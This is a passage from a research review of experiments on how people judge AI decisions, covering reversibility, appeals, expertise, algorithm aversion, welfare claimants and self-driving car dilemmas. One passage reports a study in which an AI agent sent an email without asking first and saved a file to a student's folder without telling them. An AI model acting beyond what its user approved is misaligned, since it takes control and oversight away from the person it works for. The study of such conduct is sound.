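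A few participants preferred a less accurate system because they expected its decisions to be easier to overturn. One American chose a face recognition system that was right only 75% of the time, reasoning that the police would then not treat a match as proof. This is a coherent reason to give up accuracy, but ratings of how much people value explanations would not reveal it. The workshops had only sixty participants, too few to show how common this reasoning is.

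People generally want a human, not another algorithm, to review an algorithm's decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because people expect to be able to sway a human. Consistent with this, its online study found that people with a greater general desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. The study measured that desire but did not vary it, so some other trait could explain the link.

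### Governments that can't take the work back

In an experiment published in May 2025, Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to the prospect of a government that can no longer do without its AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. One described human officials, and another described an AI and its benefits. Each of the other three added a paragraph to the AI description about either dependency on the AI, the difficulty of challenging its decisions or the secrecy of its criteria.

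Participants then rated statements about losing control over government decisions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Description | Average feeling of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus decisions that are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, plus secret criteria | 5.43 |

The dependency paragraph raised the feeling of lost control by about 0.93 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, compared with an AI that had only benefits. This was much larger than the 0.36-point effect of introducing AI at all. Trust in government rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 with an AI that had only benefits, but each of the three added paragraphs lowered it to below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read one of these paragraphs wanted the state to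 use less AI.

Irreversibility probably did not cause the dependency paragraph's effect. In the tax version, the paragraph says that a return to human auditing would hardly be possible. It also says that the authority laid off its auditors, that the AI made systematic errors which nobody could explain, and that experts call the dependency dangerous. Any of these could worry a reader. The bail version also made people feel less in control, even though it never says that the courts couldn't go back. It describes judges who defer to the AI and lose their skills.

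The three added paragraphs also had almost identical effects, although they described very different problems. People may care equally about all three problems, or they may just have reacted to bad news about a government AI. A paragraph about an unrelated defect, such as a budget overrun, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

As evidence on appeals, the paragraph on challenges has a similar weakness. In the tax version, overworked officials approve the AI's assessments without reading them, the AI is the first to review objections, and taxpayers can get a human review only by going to court. In Horvath's experiment, one line of a table showed whether an appeal was possible, and the other lines varied randomly and independently of it. This gives a cleaner estimate of how much people value the right to appeal.

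### Outcomes that nobody can undo

None of these experiments varied whether people could undo the consequences of a decision. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned this, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Being able to override or appeal a decision is therefore only a proxy for being able to reverse its outcome, and a poor one when a successful appeal comes too late to help.

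The closest study is Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*. Twenty computer science students at an American university used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and change files on a computer, for five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task they rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

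| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

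All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and one who had told the agent to send it still thought the agent should have paused for a review. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw their trust, but that actions that are both irreversible and visible to outsiders appear to.

The role of irreversibility is less clear because the study also classed the file check as irreversible, yet students trusted the agent with it and had little wish to approve its actions. The difference is that the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it, whereas it sent the email itself. The students wanted a chance to override the agent before it acted. Eight of them also disliked finding that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, even though they could delete the file.

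The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, which may account for some of the lost trust. The study had only one email task and no random variation, so it can't separate these causes. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding the stakes constant.

Holding the stakes constant is difficult because a decision that people can undo does less harm on average. Suppose an AI that screens tenants wrongly rejects an applicant. In the reversible version, the flat stays empty for a week, half of all mistakes come to light in that time, and those applicants get the flat after a short delay. In the irreversible version, another tenant moves in the same day. If losing the flat does 100 units of harm and the delay does 10, a mistake does 100 units of harm in the irreversible version but an average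 of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 in the reversible one. Participants who object more to the irreversible version may only be objecting to the greater harm.

Researchers could add a third version, in which the loss is permanent but worth only 55, perhaps because the flat is less desirable. If people accepted the AI less readily in this version than in the reversible one, they would be reacting to irreversibility itself. If they accepted it equally in both, reversibility would matter to them only because it affects how much harm they expect.

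## Experiments on how much expertise a decision needs

In research on AI decisions, expertise can belong to the decision, the respondent or the AI. Kidney allocation illustrates all three:

| | Meaning | In kidney allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Required expertise | How much training people think a human would need | Years of medical training |
| Own expertise | How much the respondent knows about the subject | A lot for a transplant surgeon, little for most people |
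| Perceived AI skill | How well people think the AI can do the task | Perhaps high for matching tissue types, low for judging how a patient will cope |

Someone with no medical training may think a surgical task takes years to learn and still believe that an AI does it better than any surgeon. Most well-known experiments changed what people believed about the AI's skill or compared respondents with different expertise. Few compared decisions that need different amounts of training.

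### Perceived skill before and after mistakes

In experiments run by 2018, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. Participants made an estimate, read some advice and then made a second estimate:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds. She reads advice that says 163 and changes her guess to 153, so she has given the advice a weight of 50%. All participants in a task received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people:

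| Task | Participants | Weight on the algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

This preference surprised the 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues had asked to predict the result of the third task. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight. However, none of these tasks requires training, and the human advisers were ordinary participants, so the results are weak evidence of how people would choose between an AI and a qualified professional.

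Confidence in an algorithm can fall once people see it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. Participants predicted either how well MBA students had done, using facts from their applications, or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In four of the experiments, participants were assigned at random to see practice forecasts by the model, the human, both or neither before choosing.

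The model was more accurate every time. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This was generally true even of those who had watched it beat the human. On a five-point scale, confidence changed as follows, compared with people who had seen no forecasts:

| Experiment | Confidence in the model after seeing only its forecasts | Confidence in the human after seeing only human forecasts |
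|---|---|---|
| Students, participant's own forecasts | −0.55 | −0.23 |
| States, own forecasts | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| States, repeated with 1,036 people | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | −0.44 | −0.32 |

In each experiment, participants lost more confidence in the model than in the human, but the difference was fairly small when the human was a stranger. Some of the leniency towards humans may therefore be leniency towards oneself. Logg and colleagues found something similar when they gave the same task about states to 403 people who had seen no forecasts. Of these, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

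Unrealistic expectations may also have contributed. In the larger experiment on states, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

These two lines of research are compatible, although people often cite them as opposites. Participants in Logg's experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw it perform.

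### The respondent's own expertise

In 2016, Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Both groups estimated the weight of a person in a photograph and the probability of three events, which concerned Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the EU by July 2017. The online group gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either.

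Logg and colleagues conclude that this reluctance made the professionals less accurate, since online participants who received the algorithm's advice forecast better than professionals who did. This conclusion rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they happened. The study scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst):

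score = 2 × (probability given to what actually happened − 1)²

The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42 on the three events. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.50 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The professionals may have been too attached to their own views, but distrusting this advice was not obviously a mistake.

The comparison also doesn't isolate expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online group, and the professionals were seven years older on average. The main test combined all four questions, including the ones about the photograph and Tesla, on which the researchers expected neither group to feel expert. If the professionals resist advice regardless of the subject, their knowledge of national security can't be the whole reason.

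AI experts, as opposed to experts in the subject of the decision, tend to view AI more favourably than the public does. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios about possible developments in AI. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value.

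The two groups held similar views about AI that makes medical diagnoses but differed over AI that decides legal cases. Both tasks need years of training, so required expertise alone can't explain why the groups differed only over legal cases. The experts may be optimistic because they know what AI can do, or because optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, and a survey can't distinguish these explanations.

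### Skills that people think machines lack

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare humans with the model on particular abilities. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, and humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Their answers about treating cases individually depended on the task. On a scale where 3 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured humans, the averages were about 3.5 for students and 2.9 for states. The statistical model applied one formula to every case in both tasks, so participants apparently thought that students, but not states, need individual attention.

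Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that consumers often assume algorithms will be less effective where humans rely on intuition or emotion. The evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

How subjective a task seems can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of this research, describes two Facebook adverts for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the algorithm, and the other added that studies favour using objective, quantifiable data to choose whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second. Both adverts concerned the same decision, so a difference in stakes probably doesn't explain the result. However, clicking on an advert is a much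 smaller commitment than letting an algorithm choose a partner.

Logg's participants, by contrast, gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's, even when predicting romantic attraction. This may be because the human advice came from 48 strangers who knew no more about the couple than the participants did, whereas someone who wants dating advice can ask a friend who knows them well.

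Beliefs about subjective tasks may also have changed since 2019. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions. The experiment varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Economic questions are far less personal than dating, though, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one.

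#### Patients who think their case is unusual

Medical decisions need technical knowledge, but patients may also want someone to consider what is unusual about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports nine sets of studies which found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a human and would pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

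Several results support this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The medical need stayed the same across these descriptions, which suggests that people were reacting to what they thought the AI could do.

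Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge. They found that people preferred a human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had outperformed the human, they clearly preferred the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply that their claim had always been about cases in which everything else is equal, and that they see resistance to AI as one consideration among several.

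Suppose a patient would accept up to about three percentage points less accuracy to have a doctor diagnose her instead of an AI. She would choose a doctor who is right 90% of the time over an AI that is right 91% of the time, but would choose the AI if it were right 96% of the time. An experiment that offered only the less accurate AI would make her look firmly opposed to AI.

#### Judging skill without being able to check it

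Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people resist medical AI because they believe algorithms are hard to understand and overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. For example, a patient may find an AI's reading of a scan mysterious without realising that she also couldn't explain how a radiologist tells a tumour from a harmless cyst.

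If so, a doctor could reduce a patient's resistance to AI by showing her how little she knows about medical judgement, without making the AI any easier to interpret. This would correct a mistaken belief, but it might also make her trust doctors less.

In two more recent preregistered studies by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), participants read identical medical advice with different labels. When the label named an AI, they thought the advice less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it, even if the label also mentioned human supervision. Longoni's participants, however, did not object to an AI that supported a human's decision. Perhaps people see supervision as a weaker guarantee than having a doctor decide.

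The preference for doctors over AI can reverse when advice is unlabeled. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports on an experiment in which 300 people judged medical advice without knowing who or what had written it. They found the AI's responses more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong.

These participants could judge whether the advice was clear and sounded confident, but most people lack the training to check whether it is correct. For decisions that require a lot of expertise, they usually have to rely on a general impression of AI, a label or a published success rate.

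### Comparing decisions that need different amounts of training

Two recent studies come closer to testing required expertise itself. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 100 of their 197 participants about AIs that would do five jobs. Official American figures on the education needed to enter each job guided the selection:

| Job | Usual education on entry |
|---|---|
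| Telemarketer | None |
| Interviewer who determines eligibility for benefits | High school |
| IT support specialist | Some college |
| Elementary school teacher | Bachelor's degree |
| Lawyer | Doctoral or professional degree |

Support for developing the AIs tended to fall as the education required for the job rose, but not steadily. The AI teacher was the least popular of the five, with support from about 38% of participants, compared with about 83% for the most popular. The AI lawyer had more support than the AI teacher, even though lawyers need a longer education. In their written answers, some participants described empathy as essential to being human and absent in AI. If participants think teaching depends on empathy more than legal advice does, this would help explain why fewer of them supported the AI teacher.

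The other 97 participants judged five health uses, from suggesting healthier food to giving medical advice before a consultation. On average, about 84% supported developing these, compared with 59% for the jobs. However, an AI that takes over a job also threatens somebody's income, while most of the health uses only offer extra help, so the study can't isolate the effect of education. Official entry requirements may also differ from what people believe a job takes.

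Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, asked people in the United Kingdom about driving and air traffic control. In a sample of 301, participants thought that it takes about 1.9 years of experience to become a proficient driver and 4.2 to become a proficient controller. A representative sample of 988 then rated how much they trusted humans and AI in each role, from 1 to 10. These are the estimates when the AI is only a tool:

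| | Trust in the human | Trust in the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 7.7 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Air traffic control | 8.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

In the study by Mei and colleagues, people trusted AI slightly more in air traffic control than in driving, but their trust in humans increased by more. The study's conclusion that algorithm aversion is stronger in air traffic control is therefore true only of the gap between trust in humans and trust in AI. People may credit licensed controllers with a skill that they don't expect of ordinary drivers.

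In the same study, participants rated their trust again after reading that the human or AI had made a mistake, which had since been fixed. In air traffic control, trust in the human fell by about 1.5 points and trust in the AI by about 1.3, though people still trusted the human more. Dietvorst's 2015 results would suggest a larger fall for the AI, so this is a reason not to generalise from them. But Mei's participants read about a single failure, whereas Dietvorst's saw a series of inaccurate forecasts.

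People don't always reject an algorithm when the alternative is a human expert. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 211 people in the United Kingdom to choose between an algorithm and a human expert for investing part of their income. Participants read how much profit each was likely to make and whether they would have the final say. Across all versions of this information, the average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), which was not distinguishable from indifference.

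*In Praise of Computation* presents preliminary findings that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. Some people may therefore object to handing over a decision even if they accept that the algorithm is more skilled.

### Why required expertise could work in both directions

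A plausible explanation for these results is that required expertise makes people care more about which decision-maker has the necessary skill. As a simplified model:

preference for the AI = importance of skill × (perceived AI skill − perceived human skill)

Suppose a patient rates skill out of 10. For finding a tumour on a scan, she gives an AI 9 and a doctor 8, so she prefers the AI by 1 point. For deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery, she gives the AI 4 and the doctor 7, so she prefers the doctor by 3 points. If the importance of skill doubles, these preferences grow to 2 and 6 points. Requiring more expertise would then raise her acceptance of AI for the scan and lower it for the surgery. A study that averaged over many decisions might find little effect, even if the effects on individual decisions were strong.

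Longoni's participants shifted towards the AI when they knew that it performed better, which fits the model. The model fits people's resistance to an AI teacher too, if they think that teaching takes human judgement. It is also compatible with Nussberger and colleagues' tentative finding that people favour accuracy more when they think a decision needs expertise. But these studies were not designed to test the model, and none varied required expertise and perceived AI skill independently.

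#### Separating expertise from stakes

Required expertise may just be a proxy for stakes. Societies demand long training mainly for work where mistakes do serious harm, and high stakes also give people a reason to care who is more skilled. Mei's participants rated the worst possible outcome at about 9.3 out of 10 for air traffic control and 7.8 for driving, so the larger gap in trust could come from the training, the danger or both. The jobs in Mun's survey also differ in stakes, since a bad lawyer can do far more damage than a bad telemarketer.

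This objection is weaker against the experiments by Castelo and Longoni, because they changed how people saw a task or an AI's abilities without changing the decision itself. They show that beliefs about skill matter when the stakes stay the same, but not that the amount of training matters.

To test that, researchers need decisions in which training and stakes don't go together:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
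|---|---|---|
| Little training | Sorting lost umbrellas by colour | Checking a patient's file for a penicillin allergy |
| Years of training | Dating an ancient coin worth a few euros | Looking for a bleed on a brain scan |

If people accept an AI equally for the umbrella and coin tasks, and less for both high-stakes tasks, stakes explain the difference. If they accept it more for one of the two low-stakes tasks than the other, required expertise may matter in its own right, although those tasks also differ in other ways.

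A vignette experiment can remove most of those other differences by describing a single decision. Some participants might read that staff learn to assess a type of insurance claim in an afternoon, and others that it takes five years. Both groups would read that the same amount of money was at risk and that the human alternative was fully trained. Researchers would still have to measure how high participants thought the stakes were, because five years of training may suggest that mistakes are serious. They could also vary how the AI had compared with trained staff in past tests. If the model is right, longer training should make people more favourable to an AI that had done better than the staff and less favourable to one that had done worse.

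## Experiments on who is affected and how many

Someone who lives on income support has more to lose from a faulty benefits AI than someone whose taxes pay for it. If personal exposure shapes attitudes, the two should judge the AI differently. This is hard to test because people likely to face a decision usually differ from everyone else in other ways too.

### Benefit claimants and non-claimants

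Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 987 Americans in February 2022 whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI should handle a benefit application. Participants read that public servants take eight weeks on average. The AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections, which gave 36 combinations. Participants rated each combination from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

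The 506 people who answered from their own position were willing to accept, on average, 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. At that rate, an AI that saves three weeks with 10 points more false rejections is about as attractive as one that saves two weeks with 7.6 points more.

About a fifth of these people were receiving benefits, and they were less willing to accept the AI in every one of the 36 combinations. The average gap was 5.9 points. It was widest, at about 13 points, where the AI was only a little faster and a little less accurate than the staff, so claimants probably object to something besides the extra errors. In September 2022, Dong and colleagues repeated the study with 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, about half of whom were receiving Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and found a gap of 5.7 points.

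Relative to the length of the wait, British and American participants made the same trade, accepting about 2 percentage points more false rejections for a 10% shorter wait. The British accepted 5 points more per week saved, twice as many as the Americans, but a week was a larger share of their wait. They had read that public servants take four weeks, while the Americans had read eight.

A third study in December 2024, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, produced almost the same rate. The percentages were also clearer, because participants read that public servants wrongly reject 30% of applicants and that a 10% higher chance of false rejection would make this 33%. "2% more" therefore meant 0.6 percentage points. In the earlier studies, some participants may have understood "5% more false rejections" as five more wrongful rejections per hundred applicants, and others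 as one more for every twenty that staff already make.

The third study offered no human alternative, so it could not show a dislike of AI as such. It did show what the two groups wanted from an AI:

| Change | Effect on non-claimants' choices | Effect on claimants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% shorter wait | +19 percentage points | +11 |
| 50% higher chance of false rejection | −64 | −58 |

Across all levels, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy 9% less. The difference in speed seems odd, because claimants depend on the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities, which non-claimants fail to recognise. Alternatively, people already on benefits may think more about losing a payment than about waiting for the first one.

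The right to appeal, one candidate for such a priority, did not significantly increase willingness to accept the AI. Half of the British participants read that applicants could appeal to a public servant, and they believed it. Horvath and colleagues had found that a right to appeal mattered a great deal, but their participants compared AI systems with and without one. In this experiment, each participant read only one version and compared an AI with a public servant.

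### What each group got wrong about the other

The remaining participants answered from the other group's position. Non-claimants imagined applying for a benefit, and claimants imagined somebody else in their city applying. In the British study, these participants earned a small bonus for every answer within five points of the other group's real average.

Combining the gaps that Dong and colleagues report gives the average position of all four groups, relative to claimants who were answering about their own application:

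| Who answered, and about whose application | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants, about their own | 0 | 0 |
| Claimants, about someone else's | +1.1 | +4.8 |
| Non-claimants, about someone else's | +5.9 | +5.7 |
| Non-claimants, imagining their own | +6.4 | +4.2 |

The preprint *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024) found that non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in the United Kingdom. Imagining their own application barely changed their answers, which rose by 0.5 points in one country and fell by 1.5 in the other. They mostly gave their own opinion, which reflects false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

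American claimants made much the same mistake in reverse. They moved 1.1 points towards the AI when they should have moved 5.9. Fewer than a hundred claimants did this task, so the estimate is imprecise. British claimants came within a point of the right answer. The bonus can't be the whole explanation, because non-claimants could earn it too. Dong and colleagues cite theories that marginalised groups have more opportunity and more reason to learn how the majority thinks than the majority has to learn how they think.

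These errors are modest on a 100-point scale, but their shared direction matters for policy. A ministry that surveys the general public about a benefits AI hears mainly from people who will never deal with it. Officials who try to correct for this by imagining what they would want as claimants will probably still overestimate support.

### Exposure or group membership

Claimants differ from other people in more than their chance of being judged by a benefits AI. They are poorer on average, some are ill or care for relatives, and many have dealt with the agency before. A man who once lost his payments over a missing letter may distrust any change to the system, even if he is about to start a job and will never claim again. The gap of nearly six points reflects these differences as well as personal exposure to the AI's decisions.

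Random assignment of perspective removes these differences, because the non-claimants who imagined applying had similar incomes and histories to those who judged somebody else's application. The small changes of 0.5 and −1.5 points are therefore effects of the instructions. But the instructions only made people imagine being exposed. A software engineer who pictures herself filling in a benefits form still has a salary and doesn't know what it is like to need the money urgently. Neither the comparison between groups nor the imagined application therefore isolates the effect of real exposure. The experiments that asked people to imagine being a patient have the same limit as the imagined application.

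The British study asked non-claimants how likely they were to claim benefits in the near future, which is close to a measure of personal exposure. Dong and colleagues report that neither this likelihood, nor having claimed other benefits in the past, nor knowing a claimant noticeably improved people's predictions about claimants. They do not report whether people who expected to claim were less willing to accept the AI, which would be a better test of exposure than comparing claimants with everyone else. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) mentions that the researchers are now extending the work to vulnerable groups in Denmark.

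### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Researchers can also avoid comparing different groups by asking the same people what an AI should do in general and what they would want for themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) did this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online studies of Americans between June and November 2015. Participants imagined a self-driving car that must either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

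In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, imagining a family member in the car with them lowered people's moral rating of the sacrifice, but the average remained above the middle of the scale. Yet the same people were reluctant to buy such a car. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for one that would always protect its passengers.

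In the fourth study, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. A buyer is exposed to her own car's program as a passenger and to everyone else's as a pedestrian. Whatever other people drive, she is safer in a car that protects her. But if everyone buys such a car, more people die than if no one did.

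Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring all cars to minimise deaths. In the sixth study, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The law might therefore increase deaths by delaying the adoption of self-driving cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and that requiring them to sacrifice passengers to save more people would prevent another 50. If this requirement delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for the extra deaths.

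In these studies, exposure had a much larger effect on what people wanted for themselves than on what they thought was right. A survey about whether an AI decision is acceptable could therefore miss the effect almost entirely. But the purchase question differs from the moral one in more than exposure, because buying a car also involves money and an interest in self-driving cars. Even the protective car scored a fairly low 50, which suggests that many participants did not want a self-driving car at all. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they measured opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and that it might not last.

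### Letting an algorithm divide one's own earnings

Unlike these participants, those in the online experiment *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) were personally affected by an AI's decision. Of the 212 participants, nearly all students, 192 earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired these players and asked each to choose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. Players later exchanged their tokens for cash.

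The human was one of the other 20 participants, who were paid a flat fee and told to make a fair decision. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those people had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with 76% probability.

Participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer it mainly when a human might be biased. To test this, they told some pairs which of two paintings each player and the human decision-maker liked better, a trivial detail known to make people favour their own group. This information made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm.

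After seeing the results, however, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale, even when the outcome was equally good for them. The algorithm also made more decisions that fitted no single principle of fairness (13%, compared with 3% for humans), because it handled each type of token separately. For instance, it might split the tokens from luck equally but give all the tokens from effort to the player who had earned fewer. Participants rated such decisions 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

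Being affected by a decision therefore doesn't always make people want a human to make it. This need not conflict with the results for benefit claimants, because the players' alternative was an untrained stranger, while the claimants' was a public servant whom the study usually described as more accurate than the AI. Some players may also have preferred the opinion of several hundred people to that of one, without particularly liking algorithms. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

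Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human, but those who had earned more through luck were not. Perhaps the first group thought a person would see that they deserved the money. The decision affected everyone who made this choice, so the experiment cannot show how people with nothing at stake would have chosen. The stakes were also low, with an average payment of €8.72. The researchers were presenting the work at conferences in 2019 and 2021, so most of the data probably predate ChatGPT.

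### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

A field experiment that began in February 2023 assigned exposure to algorithmic decisions at random. The researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Workers first said how much they supported using algorithms in public policy, such as in decisions about parole, food stamps and police patrols. Three days later, they learned whether they had got a $1 job or the $3 job most of them wanted. Some were told that an algorithm had made this decision, and others that a member of the human resources team had. In fact, the researchers had randomly assigned both the job and the stated decision-maker, and the two jobs involved the same work.

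Several days later, 1,502 workers answered the policy questions again in a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. Being hired or passed over by an algorithm had not changed their views. The largest estimate was a shift of 0.01 on the index of support, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 0.025. The researchers also randomly assigned some workers to read favourable comments about AI as part of the job, which shifted support by more than 0.04.

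Almost three quarters of the workers with an algorithmic boss correctly identified it as an algorithm at the end. They were less satisfied with their assignment than workers with a human boss, and they put less effort into the job. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But their dislike didn't extend to algorithmic decisions about food stamps or parole.

Who worked for the algorithm was random, so workers' incomes, politics and liking for technology can't explain the results. But the experiment tested whether experiencing one AI decision changes opinions about others. It changed workers' familiarity with AI decisions, but not their personal exposure to those other decisions. For example, losing $2 to an algorithm didn't make a worker more likely to come up for parole. Kramer and colleagues had found that people leaned towards computers for tasks they knew computers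 already did. This experiment suggests that such an effect may not spread from one kind of decision to another.

A closer test of exposure would need a real decision that some people face by chance. For example, a benefits agency could try out an AI in randomly chosen offices, and researchers could ask claimants at all of its offices about the AI before it had decided any cases. Claimants at the chosen offices would be like the others on average, except that the AI was about to judge their own cases. Even this test would show the effect of exposure only among claimants, not how a secure professional would react to suddenly needing income support.

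### Large numbers, alone and side by side

People often fail to take numbers into account when they value something. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope neglect. One explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and choose an amount based on how that makes them feel. Another is that 20,000 means little without a second number to compare it with, as with the vaccine supplies that Nussberger and colleagues described.

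If attitudes to AI work the same way, people who read about a system that decides 2,000 cases will judge it much like one that decides 200,000. Reporting errors as a rate could make this worse, because "wrong in 4% of cases" reads the same for both systems, although it means 80 mistakes for one and 8,000 for the other.

The number of people affected strongly influences choices when people see the outcomes side by side. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each scenario showed two possible outcomes, which varied in nine ways, including the number of people and their age, sex and social status. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were to save more lives, to save humans over pets, and to save the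 young over the old.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants who drove a virtual car towards groups of computer-generated people also generally spared the larger group.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine forced visitors to value some lives above others. In April 2019, they gave some of their British and American participants a third option, to treat both sides equally. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose to treat both equally.

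This objection is much stronger for sex or status than for numbers. "Treat equally" is ambiguous when one group has five members and the other has one. It could mean ignoring the size of the groups, or it could mean counting every life the same, in which case the car should save the five. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered features of the situation, such as how many people it could save, to one that also considered age, sex and status. Participants could not choose a car that ignored numbers.

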